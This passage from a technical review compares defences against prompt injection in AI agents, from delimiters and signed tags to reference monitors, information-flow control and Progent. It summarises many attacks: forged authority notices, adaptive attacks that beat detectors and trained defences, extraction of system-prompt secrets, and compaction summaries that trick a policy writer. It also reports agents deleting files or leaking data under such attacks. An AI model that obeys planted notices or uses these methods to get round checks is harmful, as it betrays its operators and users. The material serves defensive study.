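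*AgentSecBench* (2026) explains why a low violation rate is weaker evidence for a delimiter than it looks. A delimiter leaves the hostile text in the prompt, so the rate measures only how one model responded to it. If the harness removes the text instead, an auditor can confirm the removal without knowing how the model interprets warnings.

Leong found that written defences can work well on particular models. In tests with 100 trials per condition, they reduced deletions by GPT-4.1-mini from 100% to 1%, and deletions by GPT-5.1, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro to zero. Leong then ran an automated attacker that did not know the wording of the defence. Within 50 attempts, it found a notice that worked every time against the best single defence for GPT-4.1-mini. Another run produced a notice that worked on all 120 tasks in a new set.

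The same kind of attacker failed in 900 attempts against Claude Sonnet 5. The successful attack on GPT-4.1-mini stopped working in later tests, when that model no longer deleted anything even without a defence. Leong could not determine whether the provider had changed the model, so the earlier success shows a weakness in one model at one time.

### Secret words and tags

An attacker can't copy a secret code without knowing it. If every genuine update carries the code and no forged one does, the text-only bound no longer limits how well a judge can tell them apart. This works only if the code stays secret and the model checks it correctly.

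*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) replaces sensitive words in the user's commands with secret ones. When the user asks to delete a file, an encoder swaps "delete" for a nonsense word before the request reaches the main model. The model produces the real deletion command only when it receives the nonsense word, and produces an invalid command when it receives the ordinary one.

None of the unsigned commands in Suo's small test produced a real deletion. A version built on ChatGPT-4 correctly handled every signed command, while a fine-tuned ChatGLM-6B handled 73–100%, depending on command type. The attacks were ordinary deletion commands, and none was designed to defeat the scheme.

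Signing the user's commands would not protect the office assistant, because the employee's request is genuine and would carry a valid signature. The operator would have to sign changes to the policy instead.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FATH*, used tags that change with every query. Their system has four steps:

1. A program uses a secret key to compute five short tags. It uses a message authentication code, a standard method for producing tags that nobody can forge without the key.
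2. The program puts the user's instruction inside one tag and the outside text inside another.
3. A written security policy tells the model to respond to every instruction it finds, but to put its response to the user in an "authorised" section and everything else in an "unauthorised" one. Separate secret tags mark these sections.
4. Ordinary code extracts the authorised section and discards the rest.

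An attacker who knows the whole design still can't predict the tags for the next query. But the model assigns each response to a section, and the code in step 4 accepts that assignment.

Wang and colleagues tested this with an adaptive attack that used made-up tags and tried to get its response into the authorised section. The attack never succeeded against GPT-3.5. It succeeded against Llama 3 8B in 26–34% of cases on one benchmark but never on InjecAgent. The real tags stayed secret, so Llama failed by misapplying the policy.

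Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On GPT-3.5, the adaptive attack succeeded in 6–18% of cases without the secret tags and 34–56% without the security policy. The protection thus depended more on the model following written instructions than on the secret. They acknowledge this and expect the method to work less well on models that follow instructions poorly. The defence also lowered answer quality, with an AI judge's average score falling from 7.9 to 6.9 out of ten for GPT-3.5 and from 8.3 to 6.7 for Llama 3.

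Models also often leak secrets from their system prompts. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code in the system prompt of 363 models, with an instruction never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then posed as a user and tried to get the code from each model. It succeeded with 296. The researchers discarded another 17 and had not obtained the code from the remaining 50, though those may still be unsafe.

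The figure counts models that leaked at least once, and the sample includes many cheap and specialised models. The attacker also talked to the models directly, whereas the office attacker can only plant documents. Even with these caveats, the figure is a reason not to rely on a permanent password in the prompt. A leaked FATH tag does less damage, because the next query uses a different one.

Other defences try to detect tampering instead of proving who wrote the text. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while the suspicious text is present, and treats failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. Nasr and colleagues got past Data Sentinel in every case. Their attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with it.

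### Signatures on parts of the prompt

Software can check a signature more reliably than a model can. *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) wraps each part of the prompt in a "fence" that records its type, source, timestamp and trust rating. A digital signature covers the content and these details. Before the prompt reaches the model, a gateway checks every signature and rejects the prompt if one is invalid. An attacker can write a fake "trusted" fence in a document but can't give it a valid signature.

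The gateway guarantees that the labels are genuine, but not that the model obeys them. Current models haven't been trained on what the fences mean, so Peh explained them in the prompt. With that explanation, successful attacks fell from 260 of 300 to none of 300 on models from two providers. Creating and checking the fences took about 0.22 seconds.

Zero successes in 300 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1%. That bound applies only to attacks like those tested, which were explicit commands placed in untrusted text and attempts to forge a fence. Peh did not test planted text written as if it came from the system or written to persuade the model. In the office example, the gateway would correctly label the attacker's document as untrusted, but the model would still have to disregard the document's claims about the operator.

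Two other designs have the same limit. *A2AS* (2025) puts a short hash in the tags around each prompt, which lets software reject a prompt whose hash doesn't match. Leong put a signed, expiring token in the system prompt and told the model that high-risk tool calls required it. Leong calls that part of the design advisory, because the model may ignore it.

### Training models to rank their sources

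The instruction hierarchy uses the role labels that the harness already writes. As Serpa and colleagues recount, Wallace and colleagues found in 2024 that models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from users and third parties. They defined a formal ranking of sources and trained models on examples with conflicting instructions, which made the models more robust.

A model that followed the ranking perfectly would not need to judge whether a notice in a document is authentic, because the notice would have equally little authority however convincing it was. The 296 leaks show that many models fall far short of this, since in each case the model followed a user's request over a system instruction at least once.

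Leong's tests of reworded notices show that learned resistance can differ widely between models. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.7 Flash and every Anthropic model except Claude Sonnet 4.6 never deleted anything, whatever the wording. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had ignored the original notice, obeyed a calmer version in 75% of trials. GPT-5.5 made deletions in 99% of trials when the text only presupposed authority, and in all trials when it stated that others had already agreed.

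The first group may have learned something more general than rejecting official-looking headers. But Leong did not examine how the companies trained these models, so the results can't show whether hierarchy training caused the difference.

The resistance may not last either. In Leong's tests, GPT-5.4 obeyed forged notices in every trial in July 2026 and in none on 19 August. GPT-5.2, which had resisted every rewording, obeyed in 0% of trials in July, 24% on 14 August and 9% two days later. The scripts and wording differed between some of these tests, so the provider may not have changed anything, but an operator who rents a model can't rule out that it did.

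### Reserved delimiters and special embeddings

Developers can combine training with a boundary that no one can imitate in outside text. *StruQ* (2024) divides each query into an instruction, an input and a response. According to *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), a survey, StruQ's software removes field delimiters from the data, so an attacker can't write a second instruction field. The developers then fine-tune the model to use this format.

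The same survey reports that hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against Llama and Mistral models with StruQ. StruQ reduced the success rate of an automated attack that optimises its text from 97% to 58%. Nasr and colleagues later succeeded in every case they tried. The attacker in their test could write only in the data field and had to make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task.

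Most of their attacks on defences of this type impersonated system-level instructions. The model obeyed text on the data side of StruQ's boundary, so the attacker didn't need to forge the boundary. Ye and colleagues found the same problem with role markers.

Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, also failed under adaptive testing. Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo from the reported 2% with fixed attacks to 96%. They argue that training on a fixed set of attacks does not prepare a model for new ones. In earlier research on image classifiers, training helped substantially only when developers generated fresh attacks against the model as it learned, and only against those kinds of attack.

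In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) add a few new special tokens without retraining the model. They optimise only the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. An attacker who can write only text cannot set these numbers. The researchers report robustness comparable to that of training-based defences, and developers can leave the tokens out when security matters less.

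A more ambitious design would label every token as instruction or outside text, so that the model represents the same word differently in each. This would remove the overlap between identical words that Pant and colleagues describe, but the model would still have to learn to act on the difference. StruQ's results are a reason for caution, because its model also had a boundary that the attacker could not write.

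### A second model as checker

An operator can also leave the agent unchanged and have another model review its proposed actions. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) places a checker between a customer-service agent and its tools. The harness pauses any proposed call that would change something, such as a booking. The checker receives the call, the company's policy, a checklist generated from that policy and the conversation so far. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either approves the call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing.

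Ordinary code enforces the verdict, so the agent can't ignore it. But the verdict comes from a model that reads the same conversation as the agent, including any false claims in it.

Kang and colleagues measured the share of 50 simulated airline tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four trials. With the checker, this share rose from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, it reached only 50%, which suggests that part of the gain comes from using a separate reviewer.

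They then added false claims of authority to the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse. GPT-5.4 was both the agent and the checker. The table shows how many of the 24 tasks the agent handled correctly in all four trials.

| False claim | Where it enters | No checker | Checker with policy | Checker with policy and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18 | 22 | 24 |
| A supervisor has already approved the request | User's messages | 18 | 21 | 21 |
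| The user completed the required steps earlier | User's messages | 17 | 23 | 23 |
| An administrator has waived the checks | Output of two tools | 16 | 23 | 22 |

The checker helped in every condition, though the claim about a supervisor still made the best version fail three tasks. With so few tasks, differences of one or two could be due to chance. The attack texts were fixed, so the results don't show how the checker would do against an attacker who had studied it.

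Kang and colleagues credit the resistance to users' claims to one line in the checker's prompt, which tells it to trust only what tool results confirm. That line does not protect against the administrator's waiver, because the waiver is in a tool result. In 96 trials with the waiver, the agent changed something in the airline's system 11 times without the checker and twice with it. Neither of those two errors resulted from the waiver, but the researchers acknowledge that the resistance may be specific to the text they used.

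The office assistant's false notice also arrives in a tool result. A checker with the same instruction might accept it as confirmation that the operator had lifted the ban. Hiding the conversation from the checker would keep some false claims from reaching it, but would also make it much less useful. When Kang and colleagues withheld the dialogue between user and agent, the checker let through none of the legitimate changes in 104 simulations, because it no longer had a way to check whether the customer had agreed to them.

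Simpler checkers have done poorly against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues attacked four detectors that screen text for injections, succeeding more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful injections looked harmless, so a detector could not have caught them without also flagging many harmless texts. PolicyGuard judges proposed actions instead of looking for suspicious text, which may make it harder to fool, but nobody has reported an adaptive attack on it.

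### The case for using them

The main argument for these defences is that they are cheap and stop many attacks. Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. A delimiter adds only a few tokens. PolicyGuard adds 13 to 45 seconds to each task but costs about one cent per task.

How much a lower rate helps depends on how often the attacker can try. If each forged notice succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n notices works is

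1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker needs about 7 attempts for an even chance of success at a success rate of 10%, and about 69 at a rate of 1%. Needing 69 attempts may deter someone who plants a single document, but not someone who can send hundreds of emails automatically. Real attempts also aren't independent, because an attacker who finds a text that works can reuse it, as Leong's automated attacker did on 120 new tasks.

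These defences also cover rules that software can't check from the tool call alone. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of 43 requirements in the airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. One requires the customer to confirm a booking after seeing a full summary. The same booking call is allowed if the customer has confirmed and forbidden otherwise, so a program that sees only the call must get one of the two cases wrong.

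PolicyGuard was compared with ToolGuard, which uses generated code to check a call's arguments. ToolGuard raised GPT-5.4's score from 46% to 52%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 72% to 58% because it blocked too many legitimate changes. PolicyGuard also blocked some legitimate changes. It once rejected a customer's explicit confirmation because the reply wasn't just the word "yes".

Some of the 29 requirements can be checked without a model's judgment. Ordinary software can keep a record of earlier tool calls, and an interface can record a customer's consent with a button. But for rules that no program can check, such as the one about handling customer data with care, it is better to have a model judge compliance imperfectly than to leave it unchecked.

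## Checking actions outside the model

Unlike many of the airline rules, the office assistant's ban on outside email doesn't depend on the conversation. A short program can therefore enforce it without reading the document that contains the false notice.

### The lawyer's email at a reference monitor

Suppose the operator stores the permitted domains in a configuration file, and the harness passes every tool call to a reference monitor before running it. The employee again asks the agent to send the contract draft to the lawyer.

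1. The model reads the request and the false notice, accepts the notice as genuine, and proposes an email with the lawyer's address and the draft attached.
2. The harness holds the call and gives the monitor the tool's name and arguments. The monitor doesn't receive the conversation, the document or the model's reasons.
3. The monitor looks up the stored rule for the email tool, which requires every recipient's domain to be on the list.
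4. The lawyer's domain is not on the list, so the monitor refuses the call.
5. The harness returns an error to the model and sends nothing. The model can then tell the employee that the email did not go out.

The notice fooled the model, as it sometimes did in Chen's stress test, but it did not change the file that the monitor reads. Making the notice more convincing or sending it many times would not change the file either. The operator can still lift the ban by editing the file, so this design allows genuine updates without accepting forged ones.

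The idea dates back at least to 1972, when James Anderson described the reference monitor in a study for the US Air Force. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises his three requirements. The monitor must check every access, so an assistant that can also send email from a command line would bypass it. It must be tamperproof, so the agent's file tools must not be able to edit the list of domains. It must also be small enough for people to verify, which favours a few lines of code over a second language model.

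The monitor here addresses what Norm Hardy in 1988 called the confused deputy problem, in which a program misuses its legitimate authority because of input from someone who lacks that authority. The office assistant can send email from the company's account but whoever wrote the false notice cannot, so the notice works by influencing how the assistant uses its access.

### What agent frameworks check by default

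Developers often build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the loop and the connections to tools. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. By default, none checks whether a particular call, with its arguments, is allowed.

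LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool that the model named and run it with the model's arguments. They may check the form of the arguments, but an attacker's account number has the same form as a supplier's. The Stripe toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and a key with limited permissions, then forwards details such as the amount and the customer as the model wrote them. Developers can add their own approval steps, and Stripe's servers may make further checks that the audit did not cover. Mellafe Zuvic therefore treats this gap as an unsafe default and doesn't claim a vulnerability in any of the products.

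A developer who gives the office assistant an ordinary email tool thus lets the model email anyone until somebody writes the missing check. Mellafe Zuvic's version, ScopeGate, refuses a call unless the policy lists the tool, every restricted argument has an approved value, and any payment is within a limit. Calls with side effects may also need a key that prevents accidental repeats. ScopeGate also refuses the call if the check itself causes an error.

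In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, a fixed model output contained a call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default code executed the call, but ScopeGate refused it because the account was not in the operator's verified set. In another test, two models each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten of their trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt.

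A simple check can still contain a mistake. An early version of ScopeGate rejected amounts greater than the limit, but it let through NaN ("not a number") because every such comparison with NaN is false. The corrected version accepts only finite numbers within the permitted range. It rejected all 48 malformed or disguised calls in a fixed test. In 40 rounds against an AI attacker that saw the reason for each refusal, it also rejected all 29 unauthorised attempts. ScopeGate's own developer ran these tests and they are small, but the NaN error shows why such tests are useful.

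### A fixed policy from the deployer

The simplest source for the monitor's rules is the organisation that deploys the agent. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). It sits between the agent and the services it uses, and checks both the agent's request and the service's reply.

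OBPE has two levels of policy. The owner of the data sets the most that any agent may do, and a separate policy for each agent can only reduce it. If allowed(P) is the set of exchanges that a policy P permits, then

allowed(owner + agent) ⊆ allowed(owner)

An agent's own policy cannot restore a permission that the owner withheld. If the owner's policy bans outside email, even the person who configures the office assistant cannot lift the ban, and neither can a document that the assistant reads.

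For example, an agent might have the job of summarising one project's issues in Jira, a system for tracking work, with a login that can read many projects. A request to list every issue would go through these steps:

1. The platform attaches the agent's identity to the call, outside the arguments that the model writes, so the model can't claim to be a different agent.
2. OBPE finds that the owner's policy permits the agent to list issues.
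3. It adds a condition that restricts the search to the one project, lowers the maximum number of results if necessary, and sends the changed request to Jira.
4. It removes forbidden records and fields from Jira's reply before the model sees them.

OBPE can also refuse a call or hold it until someone outside the agent decides, but the public version cannot yet resume a held call after approval.

Millstone and colleagues tested OBPE in 3,621 trials with simulated versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. The main comparison used four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. All agents in this comparison had the same six written rules about handling data, and some also had OBPE. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change took effect.

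The failure rate was 57.6% with written rules alone and 0.2% with OBPE. Weighting each group of related tasks equally gave a reduction of 41 percentage points (95% interval, 28 to 55). Written rules mostly changed what the agents revealed at the end. The rules reduced exact disclosures from 27.5% to 3.7%, but forbidden changes only from 8.1% to 5.5%. After adding OBPE to the rules, no forbidden change took effect.

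These results are strong evidence that a monitor can enforce limits that models often break when the limits are only text. They come from tests on simulated services by Redpanda Data, a company that runs a version of OBPE in production, so they don't establish how well OBPE works in a real deployment.

OBPE also did not prevent every disclosure of protected data. Across all trials with the full system, four answers contained a protected email address that the model had never received. The agents had worked out the address from a visible name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, an agent searched on a hidden email field and used the number of matches to learn what the field contained. Checking each call separately does not prevent a model from combining the results of several permitted calls.

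### Tracking where each value came from

A fixed list works less well when the right recipient changes with every task. Another approach, called information-flow control, is to record where each value came from and use that record to decide whether to allow an action.

CaMeL and FIDES both build on a design with two models. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that this design keeps untrusted data out of the context of the model that plans the agent's actions. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return extracted information.

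In CaMeL, the planning model writes a short program from the user's request, and an interpreter runs it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of the system, CaMeL tags the output of every function call with its sources and permitted readers. The tags stay with the values as the program uses them.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through an email call of this kind. The quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email, so the address is tagged untrusted. The subject and body come from trusted sources. The example policy requires a trusted subject and body but sets no condition on the address, so it allows the call. The tags are correct, but an operator worried about attackers choosing the recipient would need a different policy.

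FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and its permitted readers are those who may read both:

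readers(A and B) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

If one file is open to Ann and Ben and another to Ben and Cara, only Ben may read a summary of both.

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails tells the agent to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. That email is untrusted, so any context that contains it is untrusted too, and the policy doesn't let an agent with an untrusted context email an outside address. The policy therefore blocks the email to the attacker even if nobody recognises the injection.

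This rule alone would make many agents useless, since reading almost any email or web page would make the context untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool or have the quarantined model extract a limited answer from it.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1 than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement. Without policy checks, practical attacks got through, so labels alone were not enough. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No attack succeeded within CaMeL's threat model, although its developers demonstrated two ways for information to leak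 indirectly.

The office assistant's case differs from most of these attacks because the employee, not the attacker, supplies the lawyer's address. Both systems treat the user as trusted, so a policy that only required a trusted recipient would allow the forbidden email. A confidentiality label could stop it if the draft's permitted readers were all employees, but wouldn't stop an email to the lawyer that contained only public information. To enforce the operator's rule in full, the policy would also need the list of permitted domains.

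### Permissions derived from the user's request

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) creates a new policy for each task. A model reads the user's request and writes rules that permit only the tool calls the task needs. Ordinary code then checks every call against those rules and blocks any that no rule permits.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice:

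1. The initial policy allows the agent to search for that one email and nothing else.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy-writing model proposes adding tools to read the messages, look up the user's Slack name and post there.
3. A solver, a program that can compare sets of logical rules exactly, finds that this update widens the agent's permissions. The update takes effect only after approval.
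4. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the policy-writing model restricts posts to that recipient. The solver recognises that this narrows the permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
5. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, and the agent proposes an email. No rule permits one, so Progent blocks it.

The hostile message might also persuade the policy-writing model to add a permission for the email. The solver would classify that change as an expansion of the policy, and the approver could refuse it. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the approval step, which an operator can set to refuse every expansion, accept every expansion, or ask a person. In AgentDojo, 6% of policy updates needed approval.

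Mellafe Zuvic would rule out this design. He argues that no part of a policy should come from a model's output, even indirectly, because an injection that corrupts the call could also corrupt the permission. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) likewise warns that hostile text in a tool's output may cause Progent's update mechanism to relax its rules. Shi and colleagues use the approval step to contain this risk, which they accept in exchange for a policy that adapts to each task. The disagreement matters most when nobody reviews the updates.

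On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Permissions derived from the user's request would enforce the employee's wishes against a stranger, but they would also let the office assistant send the banned email to the lawyer, because the employee is the one asking for it. Progent can also apply permanent rules to every task, and the operator would have to make the ban one of them.

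### What a valid permission still allows

Leong built a monitor that controls what enters the agent's memory and what the agent can delete. Every legitimate memory record carries a code computed with a secret key. Software outside the model rejects any record that has a missing or wrong code, is too old, or has been used before. A deletion also needs a folder-specific token that the model never sees.

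Leong tested this in 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 750 of them, the record was forged, altered, replayed or unsigned, and the software rejected every such record before any model read it. Those trials therefore test only whether the code is correct.

The other 600 trials reached a model. Leong ran the deletions on real files and compared the folders before and after. No file outside a token's scope disappeared in any trial. The monitor blocked all 127 deletions the models attempted without a token and all 83 they aimed outside the permitted folder.

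Of those 83 attempts, 34 used a symbolic link, a file system entry that points somewhere else. The link was inside the permitted folder but led out of it. A simpler check that compared only the text of the path would have approved all 34, whereas Leong's monitor first followed the link to its target. Checking only the address on an email has the same weakness if an internal address forwards its messages to someone outside the company.

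All these checks are deterministic, so repeating the same invalid record would produce the same refusal. The zeros show that Leong's code worked as intended in the cases tested, but they are not an estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed. Leong did not test stolen keys or tokens, or simultaneous requests.

The monitor was much less useful when the agent's permissions allowed the harmful action. In 42 trials, a trusted program had signed a record containing an attacker's instructions, and the agent had a valid token for the folder named in those instructions. The agent deleted files in that folder in 31 of the trials. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, because the record was authentic and the token allowed the deletion, but nobody with authority had asked for it.

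Some of the other 11 trials failed because Leong had limited each model reply to 500 tokens, which cut off some of Claude's calls. With a higher limit, the count rose to 36 of 42, and legitimate deletions rose from 120 to 144 of 150.

The office assistant's monitor would have the same weakness. It would stop an email to the lawyer, but an attacker could still plant a document that gets the assistant to send the draft to a colleague who shouldn't see it. An operator can reduce this risk by granting narrower and shorter-lived permissions, but a list of permitted domains cannot distinguish an email the employee wants from one an attacker caused.

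### Attackers who know about the monitor

Most published results for these systems come from fixed attacks. Many in-context defences also looked strong against fixed attacks until someone adapted the attacks to them. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent against an attack designed for it. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and as the model that writes Progent's policies.

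They paired the first eight user tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo (banking, Slack and general office work) with every injected goal for that part. They ran each combination without a defence, with Progent under AgentDojo's standard attack, and with Progent under the adaptive attack. The adaptive attack described the harmful action as a necessary step with prior approval, so that the policy-writing model would permit it. The figures are averages over three runs.

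| Part of AgentDojo | Attacks succeeding, no defence | With Progent, standard attack | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under the standard attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% and 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% and 20.8% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% and 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% and 27.1% |

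On average, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the reassuring wording, aimed at the policy-writing model, also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the low success rate is partly due to a weak attack. In banking, however, the success rate nearly doubled. They dismiss this increase as within one standard deviation, but at 1.8 percentage points it is larger than both standard deviations (0.7 and 1.3). Still, three runs are too few to show whether the increase is real.

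The test covers one small model and one handwritten attack, and LaunchSafe, the company behind it, builds security tools on the same principle. The test is still some evidence that a monitor is harder to defeat than a warning in the prompt. Progent's developers reported a similar range, about 0.5–4.2%, for their own adaptive attacks with GPT-4o.

There is also reason to expect a difference, because an attacker can gradually find words that persuade a model, but no wording changes the result of comparing an address with a list. Against such a check, the attacker has to find an error in the code, influence the policy, or do harm through calls that the policy permits. Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks restricted to permitted calls, but Leong's 31 deletions show that such attacks can work.

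### Which company rules a program can check

Chen's five company rules show how much a check outside the model can enforce. Compaction raised violation rates for all five rules by 33 to 67 percentage points, so each would benefit from a check that doesn't depend on the context. The table assumes a monitor that sees only the arguments of the proposed call.

| Rule | What the monitor reads | Whether a program can check it |
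|---|---|---|
| No email to outside domains | Recipients' addresses | Yes, against a list |
| No purchases above $100 | Price, quantity and currency | Yes, for a single purchase |
| No database operations outside one region | The region | Yes, if the region is a separate argument |
| No emails in languages other than English | Subject and body | Approximately, with a language detector |
| No status reports by email | Subject, body and attachments | Only with a judgment about what counts as a status report |

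The domain check must cover copied recipients as well as the main one, and it must compare the whole domain. If it only searched the address for the company's name, an attacker could pass the check by registering a longer domain that contained the name.

The spending rule needs a simple comparison, though the NaN error shows that even this can go wrong. An agent could also split a $300 purchase into several smaller ones that each comply with the rule. To prevent this, an operator would need a limit on total spending and a monitor that records earlier purchases. OBPE's design includes such limits, but the public version doesn't implement them.

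How the monitor checks the region rule depends on the tool's design. If the tool has a field for the region, the monitor only has to compare one value. If the model writes the region into a free-form command, the monitor has to interpret the command correctly. It would be safer to change the tool, or to give it a login that works only in the approved region.

Language detection is less exact. A detector could misclassify a short message, or an English email that quotes a French contract. But a conventional detector processes only the outgoing email, so a notice elsewhere in the agent's context claiming that the company has changed its language policy can't affect the result. Even an imperfect check may therefore be safer than relying on the agent to follow the rule.

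An email call has no argument that marks the message as a status report. A search for the words "status report" would miss a weekly update with a different title, and would block an email asking when the next status report was due. Chen's grading program could score this rule because a benchmark author knows in advance what the forbidden email will contain, but an operator doesn't know this. A second model could judge the content, or the operator could block email for an agent whose job doesn't require it.

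Enforcement of three of the five rules can therefore move almost entirely out of the prompt. Enforcement of the language rule can move too if the operator tolerates some errors, but the reporting rule still needs a judge. The text of all five rules should stay in the context so that the model can avoid proposing calls that the monitor will block.

### Lost work and faulty policies

Monitors also stop agents from finishing legitimate tasks, although the loss is hard to state fairly. With OBPE, the share of requests agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of that fall was intended, because the policy required refusing or holding the request in 12 of the 71 tasks. The share agents completed usefully and without a breach rose from 22.0% to 58.9%.

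Progent's drawbacks are harder to justify in the test by Narisetty and colleagues. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a defence, yet Progent halved the share of tasks that the agent completed and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A larger model might write better policies, which would let the agent complete more tasks. A fixed check on the recipient's domain needs no extra model calls.

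A crude rule can block legitimate requests along with attacks. Leong tested a filter that decided whether to block privileged requests based on a label showing their source. Attacks fell from 18.5% to zero, but the filter also blocked every legitimate privileged request from a user or a tool.

Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text. A user may ask it to read an email and, if the email proposes a meeting, add the meeting to the calendar. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL and similar systems handle such cases by asking the user to approve the action. People who see many such requests may start approving them without reading, and an attacker can tailor the email to win the user's approval.

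A monitor also enforces a mistaken policy as reliably as a correct one. Automatic analysis can find rules that conflict or have no effect, but Millstone and colleagues point out that it can't determine what the organisation meant. If the office assistant's operator adds a large public email provider to the list so that one contractor can receive messages, the monitor will allow email to everyone who uses that provider. Labels can be wrong too. Narisetty and colleagues warn that in the deployed form of FIDES, data with no label counts as trusted.

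The policy must also cover every route to the same effect. Banning one email tool doesn't keep a draft private if the agent can post it on a public website. Checks on tool calls also can't stop the agent from giving the employee a misleading answer. Even a complete and correct policy can fail if the monitor and the tool parse the same call differently. The harness should therefore parse each call once and run exactly the version the monitor approved, as *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) recommends.

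## Proving who gave an instruction or changed a policy

A reference monitor enforces whatever policy it holds, so an attacker who can influence the policy doesn't need to defeat the monitor. In the office example, the operator changes the policy by editing a file by hand. Other systems have a model write part of the policy, as Progent does from the user's request. This is safe only if the text the model reads came from the user, and Fei and colleagues found that compaction routinely replaces the user's text with other text.

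### A summary in the user's place

An authorizer like Progent reads the request from the latest user message. After compaction, Claude Code adds the summary to the conversation as a user message, and so does Codex when it compacts locally. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, and the summary became the latest user message every time. Eight other harnesses also insert the summary as a user message, according to their source code.

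In their example, a user asks a banking assistant about spending in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the transfer because answering the question doesn't require one. When the session is then compacted, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. The user asks the assistant to continue, and Progent's policy-writing model treats the summary as the user's request and writes a policy that permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account. The policy is narrow and Progent enforces it correctly, but the attacker chose the recipient.

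The attack works because Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for every request. Progent's own integrations write one policy per session, and a later summary can't change it. But a policy fixed at the first request often blocks the user's next task. In sessions with two tasks and no attack, the agent finished the second task in 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy and 41 of 60 with a new policy for each request. Operators therefore have a strong practical reason to write a new policy for each request despite the risk.

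The researchers put the same summaries in different positions to see what gave them their influence. When the summaries were in the user's position, Progent wrote a policy that included the attacker's account in 16 of 30 episodes. When they were tool results, it did so in 0 of 28. Progent doesn't read tool results when it first writes a policy, so this comparison mainly confirms that the summaries' authority came from their position. In another test, the researchers removed the injected text from 16 summaries. The policies still gained new permissions in 9 cases, but never for the attacker's account.

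A summary that omits the account can also cause harm. Of 410 banking policies based on such summaries, 78 still allowed the attacker's transfer, usually because they did not restrict the recipient. The researchers then ran the agent under 80 policies that had this kind of gap. In 26 runs, it reread the planted text, found the account there and completed the attacker's action.

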